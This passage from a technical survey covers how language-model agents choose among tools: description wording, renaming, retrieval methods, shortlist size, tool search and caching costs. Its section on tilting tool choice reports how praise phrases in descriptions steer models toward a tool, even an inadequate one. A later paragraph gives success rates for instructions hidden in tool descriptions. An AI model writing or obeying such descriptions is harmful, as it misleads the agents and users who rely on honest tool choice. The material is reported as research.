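If two descriptions are nearly the same, the model has no sound basis for choosing between them. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, found this problem in a Microsoft workplace assistant with nine skills, which are packaged abilities that the model selects by description, much like tools. For example, the model used a general people search for a question that should have gone to a skill for finding a person's manager. More precise descriptions fixed such errors, and a language model given a list of the errors could write these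 descriptions about as well as a specialist. In *AT-AT* (2026), a coding agent searches records of past runs for recurring failures, then edits the descriptions and sometimes the tools themselves.

Rewording the descriptions didn't help when two skills overlapped. Zhou and colleagues found that a useful warning sign is a large gap between the score on the requests used to tune the description and the score on held-out requests. The remedy then is to change the tools or add an explicit rule for choosing between them. Anthropic suggests combining steps that usually go together, such as replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event with a single `schedule_event` tool. The home search could similarly replace `set_min_price` and `set_max_price` with one function that takes both limits, so the model couldn't pick the wrong one.

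Zhou and colleagues also found that a description tuned for a short, fixed list of tools helped much less when a retriever chose the candidates from about 16,000 tools. A developer who expects to add retrieval should therefore tune the descriptions with the retriever in place.

### Names that a small model expects

Small models sometimes ignore a name that is right there in the prompt and write one that seems more natural, as in the earlier case of `database_query` for `db_query_tool`. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, attribute this to naming habits that the model picked up in training. Their method, PA-Tool, changes the names to suit the model, as follows:

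1. Give the model the description of a tool or parameter, without its name, and ask for a name 32 times, with some randomness in the output.
2. For each candidate, count how many of the others are close to it in spelling.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest count. In a tie, choose the one closest to the name that the model writes with the randomness turned off.

The count for a candidate name *s* is

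φ(*s*) = the number of other candidates *s*′ with *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≤ 0.2 × ℓ

where *d* is the edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other, and ℓ is the length of the longest candidate. If the longest has 15 characters, names up to three edits apart count as close. `ascii_convert` is two edits from `ascii_converter`, so each adds one to the other's count. The method did in fact rename a tool called `Figlet`, which turns text into lettering made of keyboard characters, to `ascii_converter`. A program keeps a dictionary of old and new names and translates the model's calls back, so the tool itself doesn't change.

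Lee and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On RoTBench, a test with 568 tools, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool in 68.6% of single-turn requests with the new names, up from 58.1% with the original ones. The test has only 105 requests, so the gain is 11 requests. Renaming only the tools gave 62.9%, and renaming only the parameters gave 56.2%, slightly worse than no renaming. On MetaTool, a larger test of tool choice, the same model invented 80% fewer tool names after the renaming.

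The gains weren't universal. Qwen2.5 3B got slightly worse at requests that needed several tools, falling from 75.1% to 72.6%. On τ-Bench, where a model has to complete whole customer-service conversations, Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 9.7% to 11.1%. Larger models generally gained less, although GPT-4.1 mini improved by 12 points on MetaTool's multi-tool requests.

Renaming compared well with fine-tuning. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 MetaTool examples, it scored 61.0% on RoTBench and 82.8% on MetaTool's multi-tool requests. The original model with the new names scored 68.6% and 89.9%. The fine-tuned model was slightly better at choosing tools to suit a particular kind of user. For Qwen2.5 7B on RoTBench, restricting the output to valid tool names worked much better than renaming, with 78.1% against 55.2%.

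A simpler method, choosing the exact name that the model produced most often, did nearly as well as the spelling count in many of the tests and better in some. A developer can therefore show a small model each description, ask several times what the tool should be called, and use the most common answer. Three software developers preferred the new name in about half of their judgements and the old one in about a tenth. Most of their complaints were about lost detail, as when `ProductComparison` became `compare_options`.

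### Wording that tilts the choice

Tool descriptions influence which tools a model uses, so they can also be written to manipulate its choice. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, edited the description of one of two otherwise identical tools. Adding one assertive sentence made models use that tool more than seven times as often as the other, and combining edits raised the figure to more than 11 times. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models also choose unevenly among APIs that do the same job when nobody has tried to influence them, and that rewording the system prompt changed which APIs they favoured but did not remove the bias.

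Wang and colleagues took groups of five real MCP servers that did the same job and corrected the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini then chose the corrected server 72% of the time, when chance would give 20%. This helps developers who want people to use their servers, but it doesn't prove that the new descriptions are more informative, since empty praise can have a similar effect.

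Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured the effect of praise alone. A model received a request and the listings of two tools, and had to call one of them. Some listings contained phrases such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", which make no checkable claim. When a listing combined four kinds of praise, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, chose that tool about 43 percentage points more often. A single superlative increased a tool's selection rate about as much as a checkable fact, such as the resolution of the forecast.

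Praise could also lead the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. One task was to handle a 300 MB file, and the two tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Across four tasks with numerical limits like these, nano picked the inadequate tool 16% of the time when neither listing contained praise, and 51% of the time when the inadequate tool's listing did. Neither model made this mistake when the limit was on region or language, for example when a forecast service didn't cover the requested place. The models seem to have trouble comparing numbers in running text, particularly when the units differ from those in the request.

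The order of the listings also mattered. When the two listings were identical, nano and mini picked the first about 86% of the time. In an earlier, less controlled experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually picked the second. Most of these results come from small models, so the figures may not hold for the strongest ones, but developers often use small models for this kind of routine choice.

The risk is practical under MCP, because the company that benefits from a call often writes the tool's description. A system-prompt warning about commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five. Changing the listing worked better. When the limits appeared in separate fields and the praise was removed, nano picked the capable tool 88% of the time, compared with 49% when praise and limits shared a paragraph.

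The application assembles the prompt, so its developer can change a provider's tool descriptions. Hasan and colleagues built a program that replaces descriptions at the time of use without changing the server's code. A developer can use the same approach to delete praise of the tool, move limits into the schema (such as a mail tool's maximum of three recipients) and offer the model only one of two tools that do the same job.

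## Retrieving the relevant part of the documentation

Reading several hundred tool descriptions to make one call is slow and expensive for a model, so a retriever selects the few tools most relevant to the request. Xu and colleagues added an off-the-shelf retriever because the context windows of 2023 were too small for long documentation. Some windows now hold a million tokens, and the main reasons to retrieve have become cost and accuracy.

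### What a long tool list costs

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes an assistant connected to five MCP servers, for GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk. The documentation for their 58 tools takes up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. The number of tools is a poor guide to the length of their documentation, since GitHub's 35 tools took about 26,000 tokens and Slack's 11 took 21,000.

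The cost recurs at every step of a task. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured it at Alibaba Cloud on a task of about ten steps, with 60 tools for managing virtual networks. Claude Opus 4.5 read about 93,000 tokens at each step, and they estimated that the task cost about a dollar, even with vendors' discount on repeated text. GPT-5.2 read 27,000 tokens at each step, and the task cost 9 cents.

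Long tool lists also slow the model down. Qwen3-Plus, an Alibaba model, took 56 seconds on average to choose from 372 tools. With 15 retrieved tools, it took 6 seconds and read 21,000 tokens instead of 506,000.

The largest tool catalogues still don't fit in a model's context window. Li and colleagues could fit at most 774 of their tools into the million-token window of Gemini 3 Flash, and a single Alibaba security product needs more than 921.

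### How accuracy changes with the number of tools

Li and colleagues also tested accuracy on ToolBench, a public collection of web APIs and requests (unrelated to Xu and colleagues' test set of the same name). With 15 tools in the prompt, Qwen3.6-Plus chose the right one 92.4% of the time. With 640, its accuracy fell to 78.2%, lower than with any retriever they tried. On their own cloud tools, the share of requests where the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list of tools in the prompt grew.

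*JTPRO* (2026) found that going from 500 to 1,000 tools mainly made models worse at choosing the right tool. When they did choose correctly, they still filled in the arguments well.

Retrieval doesn't fully solve this problem, because a larger catalogue contains more near-duplicates that the retriever can confuse. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that growing a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. For example, if the library has two versions of a thermodynamic calculator with slightly different assumptions, the wrong one can push the right one off the shortlist. If both make the list, the model still has to tell them apart.

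Researchers disagree about how much shorter tool lists help. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent papers that dispute the benefit. One reports that models often attend to the right tool and still choose another. If that is the usual failure, removing tools unlike the right one won't fix it, and the developer needs clearer descriptions of the similar ones.

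A retriever is not worth adding for a small set of tools. Anthropic sees little benefit in loading tools on demand when there are fewer than ten, and recommends it once the documentation passes 10,000 tokens. Partee and colleagues put the break-even point on cost at about 25 to 28 tools, for a system in which the model itself does the searching. By either standard, all 15 home search functions can go into the prompt if their descriptions are short. Retrieval makes more sense for the 108 Google Sheets functions, which would take up about 23,000 tokens at the average size in Partee and colleagues' catalogue, about 210 tokens per tool.

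### How a retriever works

A basic retriever works in three steps:

1. **Index the tools.** Join each tool's name, description and parameter descriptions into one text, and store the texts in a form that is quick to search. This happens once, and again whenever a tool changes.
2. **Score them.** Compare the user's request with every text and give each tool a number.
3. **Pass on the top *k*.** Put the full documentation of the *k* highest-scoring tools into the prompt with the request.

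The model then chooses a tool as it would from any other list.

#### Matching words

The classic way to score is BM25, a formula about thirty years old that counts shared words. For a request *q* and a tool description *d*, a common version is

```
score(q, d) = sum over words w in q of

    IDF(w) × f(w, d) × (k1 + 1) / ( f(w, d) + k1 × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) )

IDF(w) = ln( 1 + (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5) )
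```

Here *f*(*w*, *d*) is the number of times the word appears in the description, |*d*| is the description's length in words, *L* is the average length, *N* is the number of descriptions and *n*(*w*) is the number that contain the word. IDF gives rare words more weight. The constant *k1*, which is unrelated to the shortlist's length, limits how much a repeated word can add, and *b* sets how heavily the formula discounts long descriptions. Typical values are *k1* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75.

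Suppose the catalogue has only three functions, and the request is "three bedrooms, highest price 4000".

| Function | Description | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `set_max_price` | Set the highest price a home may have | highest, price | 1.37 |
| `set_num_beds` | Set the number of bedrooms | bedrooms | 1.11 |
| `set_min_price` | Set the lowest price a home may have | price | 0.44 |

"Highest" appears in one of the three descriptions, so its IDF is ln(1 + 2.5/1.5), or 0.98. "Price" appears in two, so its IDF is ln(1 + 1.5/2.5), or 0.47. The description of `set_max_price` has eight words and the average is seven, so each matching word's IDF is multiplied by 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 8/7)), or 0.945. The score is (0.98 + 0.47) × 0.945, which is 1.37. With *k* = 2, the retriever returns the two functions needed for the request.

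People seldom use the documentation's wording in their requests, though. The request "We each want our own room and we can't go over four thousand a month" shares only the word "a" with these descriptions. A retriever that ignores common words, as many do, would give all three functions a score of zero.

#### Matching meanings

Embeddings are meant to solve this. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The retriever computes the vectors of the descriptions in advance. When a request arrives, it computes one more vector, *u*, and ranks each tool's vector *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

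cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Can't go over four thousand a month" should be closer to "highest price" than to "number of bedrooms", even though it shares no words with either. It may be almost as close to "lowest price", because the two price descriptions differ by only one word.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the Berkeley functions, pooled into one catalogue of 370, and on MetaTool. MetaTool was hard for BM25 because its tool descriptions share little wording with the requests. For instance, a request about time dilation might need a tool called `reflect_notes`. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on their cloud tools and also combined them.

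| Test | BM25 | Embeddings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 Berkeley functions: right one ranked first | 60% | 73% | |
| MetaTool, 100 candidates: right one ranked first | 33% | 60% | |
| 3,616 cloud tools: right one in the top 15 | 67.7% | 83.1% | 98.2% |

The combination did best on the cloud tools because each method catches what the other misses. Embeddings can match a paraphrase, and BM25 can match an exact product name or parameter. To merge the two rankings, Li and colleagues used reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each tool the score

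1 / (*c* + rank by BM25) + 1 / (*c* + rank by embeddings)

where *c* is a constant, often 60. A tool that comes third in both lists gets 2/63, or 0.032. A tool that comes first in one list and doesn't appear in the other gets 1/61, or 0.016, so agreement between the methods counts for more than one high rank. The whole search took about a quarter of a second or less, even with thousands of tools.

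### Why tools are hard to find

ToolRet, the largest public test of tool retrieval, has about 7,600 requests and 43,000 tools, most of them web APIs. Shi, Wang and colleagues assembled it from more than 30 existing datasets (*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, 2025).

The rankings were scored with nDCG@10. A needed tool at rank *r* in the top ten adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1) to the score, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third, and a tool below tenth adds nothing. The total is then divided by the highest possible total and multiplied by 100. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.8 when given only the request. BM25 scored 22.3, higher than ColBERT, a neural retriever that does well on ordinary documents. Adding a reranker, a second model that reads the request and each candidate together and reorders the list, raised the best score only to 35.5, and some rerankers lowered it.

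Shi and colleagues offer two explanations. First, requests and tool descriptions share very little wording. Their overlap averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for a standard collection of retrieval tests. Second, most retrievers have learned from pairs of questions and passages that answer them, whereas a tool description only describes something that could help answer a question.

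The scores probably understate how useful the retrievers are. Merging 30 datasets put many similar tools into one pool, but only the tool from the request's original dataset counts as correct. A retriever that returns an equally good weather service, for example, gets no credit for it. Shi and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that similar tools usually differ in some detail that matters, such as support for a particular language, which is true of some pairs but not all.

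Poor retrieval hurt the models that depended on it. When GPT-3.5 used retrieved tools instead of hand-picked ones on one part of ToolBench, the share of tasks it completed fell by 11.4 percentage points, to 50.6%.

#### Training the retriever

A developer can fine-tune the retriever without touching the language model. Shi and colleagues collected more than 200,000 training requests and paired each with ten wrong tools that NV-Embed-v1 had ranked highly. For a request *q* and a needed tool *t*, training reduces

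loss = −log [ *e*^sim(*q*, *t*) / ( *e*^sim(*q*, *t*) + Σ *e*^sim(*q*, *t*′) ) ]

where sim is the similarity that the retriever assigns and the sum runs over the ten wrong tools *t*′. The loss falls when the needed tool moves closer to the request than its look-alikes. Every retriever they trained improved, and the language models that used the retrieved tools completed 10 to 20% more tasks.

Gains from fine-tuning may not carry over to a different catalogue. Li and colleagues tested a retriever that other researchers had fine-tuned on ToolBench. It was almost perfect on ToolBench, but on the 3,616 cloud tools it ranked the right tool in the top 15 only 78.6% of the time, behind ordinary embeddings with no special training. Partee and colleagues, at the tool platform Arcade, fine-tuned both a retriever and a reranker on examples of tasks and tools. On ToolRet, their system placed every needed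 tool in the top ten for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25 in the same setup.

Even so, that system missed at least one needed tool for more than half of the requests, while Li and colleagues reached 98% on their own catalogue. The two tests differ in many ways. For example, Li and colleagues showed 15 tools rather than ten, and their tool names tend to describe what the tools do. A developer therefore can't learn much about a particular catalogue from a public score and has to measure recall on requests for the tools in that catalogue.

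### Rewriting the request

A language model can also rewrite the request in wording closer to the documentation's before the search. *Improving Tool Retrieval by Leveraging Large Language Models for Query Generation* (Kachuee, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who is bored, has watched television all day and wants ideas. An embedding search of the original request may well return tools for finding television programmes.

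They prompted LLaMA 13B to write up to five short descriptions of tools that could help, instead of answering the user. The retriever searched with each description and with the original request, then built one shortlist by taking the top result of each search in turn and skipping duplicates.

Prompting alone made retrieval worse. On tools not used in any training, recall at 5 fell from 75.3% with the bare request to 71.8%. Fine-tuning the model to reproduce the real descriptions raised it to 76.2%. The best method reached 78.5%. It had the model write several sets of descriptions for each training request, kept the sets that retrieved the right tools, fine-tuned the model on those and repeated the process. A stronger model than LLaMA 13B might do better without fine-tuning, but the experiment didn't include one.

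Knowledge of the subject can improve retrieval more than fluent rewriting of the query. Some of Li and colleagues' users typed only an identifier, such as the code of a virtual machine, which has almost nothing in common with any tool description. When a language model rewrote the queries, recall at 15 rose only from 80.8% to 82.4%. When the prompt also included rules matching identifier patterns to kinds of object, recall rose to 99.5%. A program that extracted the rules from the tool descriptions did just as well (99.7%).

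In ToolRet, adding a sentence about the kind of tool required also raised NV-Embed-v1's score from 33.8 to 42.7. This gain is misleading because GPT-4o wrote the sentences to fit the correct tools, so they contained hints that a live system wouldn't have.

### Tasks that need several tools

The Oakland request needs five functions. If the retriever finds four, its recall is 80%, but the program still fails. A stricter measure is completeness at *k*, the share of requests for which every needed tool is among the first *k*. Completeness falls quickly as tasks need more tools. A retriever that finds each needed tool 90% of the time, independently of the others, finds all five only 59% of the time.

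The tools a retriever misses are often ones the user has no reason to mention. For example, someone looking for a flat doesn't ask the assistant to submit the search. In a larger system, one call may need an identifier that only another call can supply, as was true of 504 of the 1,181 tools in Arcade's own toolkits. A retriever that only compares texts cannot find this dependency.

Li and colleagues met this problem with cloud infrastructure, where creating a load balancer first requires a virtual network and a switch. With 3,616 tools, ordinary retrieval returned all the prerequisites for 24.5% of requests. Letting the model search again for what was missing raised this to 56.1%. They then used a program to work out the dependencies between tools from their schemas and add the prerequisites of every shortlisted tool, which returned all the prerequisites for every request.

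For a small API, the same fix takes a few lines of code. If the Google Sheets tools always need a call to open the file, the program can include that function whatever the retriever returns. For the home search, it would always add `set_location`, `set_buy_or_rent` and `search`, and use the retriever only to select from the twelve criteria.

### How many tools to show

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it costs more and gives the model more to confuse. Plain coverage, the share of requests for which the right tool is on the list, doesn't reflect this cost, because it can only rise as the list grows. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, proposed a measure that compares coverage with luck, called bits-over-random:

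BoR = log₂(*P*_obs / *P*_rand)

*P*_obs is the retriever's coverage, and *P*_rand is the coverage of a random list of the same length, *k*. If one of *N* tools is right, *P*_rand is *k*/*N*. Each additional bit means that the retriever's coverage is twice as high relative to chance. If *k* doubles and coverage stays the same, the score drops by one bit.

The table applies the formula to the results of Repantis, Gawde and colleagues for BM25 on the 370 Berkeley functions.

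| Tools shown | Coverage | Coverage by chance | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.3% | 7.8 |
| 7.4 on average | 90.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 87.5% | 5.4% | 4.0 |
| 50 | 90.8% | 13.5% | 2.7 |

The calculation is log₂(0.908 / 0.135), or about 2.7 bits, for 50 tools and log₂(0.903 / 0.02), or about 5.5 bits, for 7.4 tools. The shorter lists gave almost the same coverage with a seventh of the documentation.

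The length of the tool list varied with the request. A small program moved down the ranking one tool at a time and decided from the scores whether to stop. In training, it received a reward of −log₂(*P*_rand) if the list contained the right tool when it stopped, and nothing otherwise, so the reward was larger for finding the tool in a shorter list.

The *k* with the most bits isn't always the best choice. In the table, that would be one tool, which leaves 40% of requests without the right function. The measure is more useful for choosing between shortlists with similar coverage. A low score also doesn't prove that the model will fail. Showing all 58 tools in Anthropic's example gives exactly zero bits, because a random list of 58 would contain the right ones too, but the model may still choose well from the full list.

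#### What happened when a model had to choose

Repantis and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the shortlists for 120 requests and required it to pick exactly one tool. For this test they retrained the program that sets the length of each shortlist, and it produced shorter lists.

| Shortlist | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
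| Varying, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The comparison they emphasize, 93.1% against 87.1% in favour of the varying lists, counts only the requests for which the right tool was on the list. These requests differ between the two cases, because the varying lists left out the right tool for many of the harder ones. Over all 120 requests, five tools did slightly better, by about two requests.

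The trade-off is clearest in the 23 requests for which BM25 had ranked the right tool between second and fifth. With five tools, the list always included the right one, and Claude chose it 61% of the time. The varying lists included it 62% of the time, and Claude chose it in 77% of those cases, or 48% overall. Extra tools distracted the model, but leaving out the right one reduced accuracy more.

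Improving the retriever helped more than adjusting *k*. When Repantis and colleagues replaced BM25 with a small embedding model, a fixed list of five tools covered 97.5% of the Berkeley requests, a higher share than a list of 50 had covered with BM25. The lists of varying length shrank to an average of 1.4 tools and covered only 85%.

A sensible way to choose *k* is to plot coverage against *k* on the test requests, find where the curve flattens, and then run the model with that *k*, a somewhat smaller one and a larger one. Li and colleagues chose 15 this way, because recall rose sharply between 10 and 15. If the curve never flattens at a reasonable length, the descriptions or the retriever need work first.

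### Using the calls already made

In a task with several steps, the request is not the only clue to the next tool. A home-search program that has just called `set_location` must call `set_buy_or_rent` next, whatever the user typed. Kher, DK and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, built a retriever at Microsoft that learns such patterns from logs of successful runs. It works as follows:

1. Store the past sequences of calls in a tree, in which each path from the root is a sequence that occurred.
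2. At each step, follow the path that matches the calls made so far in the current turn. The tools that came next in past runs are the candidates.
3. Score each candidate by (1 − *w*) × *L* + *w* × *P*. *P* reflects how often the tool came next, *L* reflects how closely the present conversation resembles the ones in which it did, and a small trained model sets the weight *w* at each step.
4. Show the language model the top *k*. If no past run took this path, or the scores are too close together, rank all the tools by their descriptions instead.

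The main test had 128 retail and telecom tools, many of them deliberately easy to confuse. With the full list, GPT-5.4 chose the same tool as the reference run at 57.2% of steps. With five tools from TRACER, the match rate rose to 61.9%, and the prompt shrank from 14,200 tokens per step to 2,800. Across four models and six test environments, TRACER beat the full list in 21 of 24 combinations.

Some of the gain came from fewer mistaken calls to a general tool when a specialized one was needed. When the right call was one of five narrow functions, such as `split_order_shipment`, GPT-5.4 with the full list of tools called the general `get_order_details` instead 36% of the time. With TRACER, this fell to 16%.

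Retrieving tools only by how well their descriptions match the conversation could be much worse than giving the model the full list. On a version of the test with 46 tools, Grok-4 chose correctly at 62.4% of steps with the full list, 70.8% with ten tools chosen by TRACER, and 35.8% with the ten whose descriptions matched best. Many steps in a longer task, such as looking up the customer's account, have little to do with the wording of the request.

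The full list did better on a banking benchmark with 103 tools. Half of all calls went to two tools. The most common tools were general ones, such as a search of the bank's knowledge base, which can be called at almost any point and so are hard to predict from earlier calls. Adding three general tools to every shortlist raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.8 points when TRACER showed ten tools. Even the best version of TRACER was 3.4 points behind the full list for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 points behind for Grok-4, but it matched or beat the full list with the other two models.

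All these figures come from tests that continued from the correct call after each step, even if the model had made a wrong one. When GPT-5.4 had to continue from its own calls, it completed 58.3% of the 128-tool tasks with TRACER and 58.2% with the full list. TRACER had to show 23% of the tools to reach this, and with shorter lists it usually did worse than the full list. After one early mistake, a run could follow a sequence of calls not found in any past run, so the retriever had only the tool descriptions to use. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gained about 14 to 15 points from TRACER on the same tasks.

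Kher and colleagues suggest showing the full list at steps that have no history. They calculate that this would raise accuracy at those steps by 38 points on average and keep 84% of the token savings. A newly released API has no history for any step, so the developer has to begin with the full list or a search of the descriptions, and can add a history once the logs contain enough successful runs.

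## Letting the model search for its own tools

A retriever that runs before the model starts can only use the user's request, which often lacks the words needed to find tools for later steps. Suppose someone asks an assistant to find flats in Oakland and send the best ones to a flatmate. The assistant won't know whether it needs an email tool or a Slack tool until it looks up the flatmate's contact details.

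With tool search, the model looks up tool documentation itself while it works. It starts with a search function, sometimes with a short index of the available tools, and receives full documentation only for the tools it finds. After a failed call or an unexpected result, it can search again. Each search adds a step, though, and a model that searches badly may not find the tool it needs.

### One search, step by step

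Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a guide for developers, sets out the procedure for Claude. For the message to the flatmate, it would go like this:

1. The program sends the user's request with a search tool and the documentation of every other tool. It marks the tools that the model doesn't need at the start with `"defer_loading": true`.
2. Anthropic's servers leave the marked tools out of the prompt, so the model reads only the request, the search tool and any unmarked tools.
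3. Once the model has found the flatmate's Slack name, it calls the search tool with an input such as `{"query": "send a Slack message"}`.
4. The server compares the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of the marked tools. It returns up to five matches, or more if the model asks for more.
5. The server inserts the full documentation of the matches into the conversation, at the point where the search took place.
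6. The model calls `slack_send_message`, and the program runs it as usual.

The documentation stays in the conversation, so the model can use the tool again without another search. Deferring a tool reduces only what the model reads, and the program still has to send every definition with each request, up to a limit of 10,000 deferred tools.

Claude can search for tools by writing a query in ordinary words, which the server uses to rank the tools with BM25, or by writing a regular expression, a pattern such as `slack|message` that matches any text containing either word. Developers can also write their own search function, such as one that uses embeddings. OpenAI suggests doing so when the available tools depend on the customer or the project.

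### What the model can see before it searches

In OpenAI's version, described in *Tool search*, the model starts with an index that gives the name and description of everything it can search for. Deferring a single function therefore saves little, because only its parameter schema is left out. The functions of an MCP server or a namespace (a named group of functions) share one entry in the index. In OpenAI's example, the index lists a group called `crm`, for customer lookup and order management. The model searches for that group and receives the function `list_open_orders`.

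OpenAI recommends groups of fewer than ten functions, with clear descriptions, because the model uses a group's description to decide whether to search it. OpenAI has also trained its models mainly to search namespaces and servers, so a long list of ungrouped functions may work less well.

Claude gets no such index unless the developer writes one. Anthropic suggests adding a line to the system prompt that lists the kinds of tool available, such as Slack, GitHub and Jira. It also advises prefixing tool names with the service, which helps here because one search for `slack_` then finds all the Slack tools.

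Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, propose a fuller index, with a summary of up to 60 tokens for every tool. They estimate that 120 summaries would take about 4,800 tokens. Their task success figures are projections from a simulation, so it is unclear how much a model gains from seeing every tool's summary instead of a list of categories.

### Measured effects

Anthropic introduced its search tool in November 2025 with results from internal tests on large tool libraries. With search, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74%, and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%, while tool definitions took up about 85% fewer tokens. In March 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark with 36 MCP servers connected. With search, the model used 47% fewer tokens than with every function in its prompt, and was equally accurate.

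Both companies were testing their own products, and Anthropic didn't give the number of tasks. They also measured savings differently. OpenAI counted all tokens, including the conversation and the tool results, which search doesn't shorten. The saving also depends on the length of the tool list. Microsoft, testing its own tool search, measured a saving of more than 60% with 50 tools and more than 97% with 1,000.

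*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) independently compared seven gateways, programs that connect a model to many MCP servers at once. Four put every tool in the prompt, and three gave the model a few functions for finding tools. The 150 tasks involved customer records, finance and travel, and the researchers added up to 1,500 tools unrelated to the tasks. The table gives the average success rate for each kind of gateway, in per cent.

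| Added tools | GPT-5.4, full list | GPT-5.4, search | GPT-5.1, full list | GPT-5.1, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.2 | 85.1 | 75.3 | 47.5 |
| 500 | 87.2 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 41.1 |
| 1,000 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 72.0 | 42.9 |
| 1,500 | 83.3 | 85.6 | 65.3 | 42.0 |

For GPT-5.4, search made little difference to accuracy. Search led by 2.3 points with 1,500 added tools, but that result comes from a single run of 150 tasks per gateway and could be due to chance. The older GPT-5.1 did much worse with search at every toolset size. Part of that loss came from the surrounding program. Running GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, instead of OpenAI's Agents SDK raised its success rate with search and no added tools from 47.5% to 71.8%. The full list still did better, at 86.7%.

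The effect on tokens was much larger. With 1,500 added tools, GPT-5.4 read 233,300 tokens per turn when given the full list and 12,600 when it used search. The full list was faster than search with no added tools (21 seconds per task against 30) but slower with 1,500 (64 seconds against 39).

The test limits how far these results apply. The added tools were easy to ignore because the researchers had removed any that resembled the tools for the task, but real catalogues contain near-duplicates. The gateways also used their own search functions, and models may do better with the vendors' built-in search, which some models have trained on.

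Search also reduced the success of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. With GPT-5.4, these attacks worked 45% to 54% of the time when the model had the full list and about 31% of the time when it used search, because a description that the search doesn't return can't influence the model. The success rate ranged from about 20% to 41% across search gateways and was lowest with Bifrost, which shortens descriptions until the model asks for more detail.

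### Prompt caching and the cost of a session

The number of tokens a model reads doesn't reliably indicate what they cost, because vendors charge much less for text that the model has just processed. For each token in a prompt, the model computes intermediate results that depend only on that token and the ones before it. With prompt caching, the vendor stores these results and reuses them for a later prompt that begins with the same text. If anything in the prompt changes, the stored results are useless from that point on.

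Tool documentation normally comes at the start of the prompt, so replacing one tool there means processing the whole conversation again. Tool search avoids this because both Anthropic and OpenAI add the new definitions at the end.

Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens of ordinary input for Claude Opus 5.5, $5 for writing to a cache that lasts five minutes, and $0.20 for reading from it. Suppose an assistant has the 58 tools and 55,000 tokens of documentation from Anthropic's earlier example, and works on one task in ten steps. The instructions and the user's request take 2,000 tokens, and each later step adds 2,000 tokens of calls and results.

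With every tool loaded, the first step writes 57,000 tokens to the cache, which costs 28.5 cents. The nine later steps read 585,000 cached tokens for 11.7 cents and write 18,000 new ones for 9 cents. The total is about 49 cents, compared with $2.64 without caching.

The other rows in the table assume that the retriever or the search returns five tools, with about 5,000 tokens of documentation in total. The search tool's own documentation takes 500 tokens, and the search adds an eleventh step. The costs exclude the model's output, which would be about the same in each case.

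| Arrangement | Tokens read | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 58 tools, cached | 660,000 | $0.49 |
| Five tools retrieved again at every step, no cache | 160,000 | $0.64 |
| Five tools retrieved once and kept, cached | 160,000 | $0.15 |
| One search, five tools added at the end, cached | 167,500 | $0.16 |

Retrieving new tools at every step uses a quarter as many tokens as giving the model the full list, but costs more. Retrieving tools once costs about the same as letting the model search, as long as the first five tools are the right ones. If the user then asks for something else and the retriever replaces those five tools, the model has to process about 25,000 tokens of conversation again. Writing them to the cache costs 12.5 cents, while reading them from the cache would have cost half a cent. Developers can avoid this by adding the new tools at the end, which OpenAI's interface allows.

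Each further search would add about three cents to this session. The full list would be cheaper than a single search only if its documentation took less than about 5,600 tokens. At the prices OpenAI announced for GPT-5.4, where cached tokens cost a tenth of the ordinary price, the ranking is the same, with search at 10 cents, the full list at 33 cents and retrieval at every step at 40 cents.

Search saves less in real sessions than this example suggests. Partee and colleagues compared Arcade's search with a cached list of 100 tools on multi-step office tasks. With OpenAI's coding agent Codex, search cut input tokens by 17% but lowered the bill by only 5.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. About 85% of the input came from the cache in either case, so most of the tokens that search removed were already cheap. The two versions completed almost the same number of tasks, 276 and 273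 of 327.

With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the bill fell by 21.8%. Only part of the saving came from search, because the search version also kept large tool results out of the conversation and gave the model a summary instead. On the 21 workflows that the researchers hadn't chosen for the size of their results, the bill fell by 7.9%.

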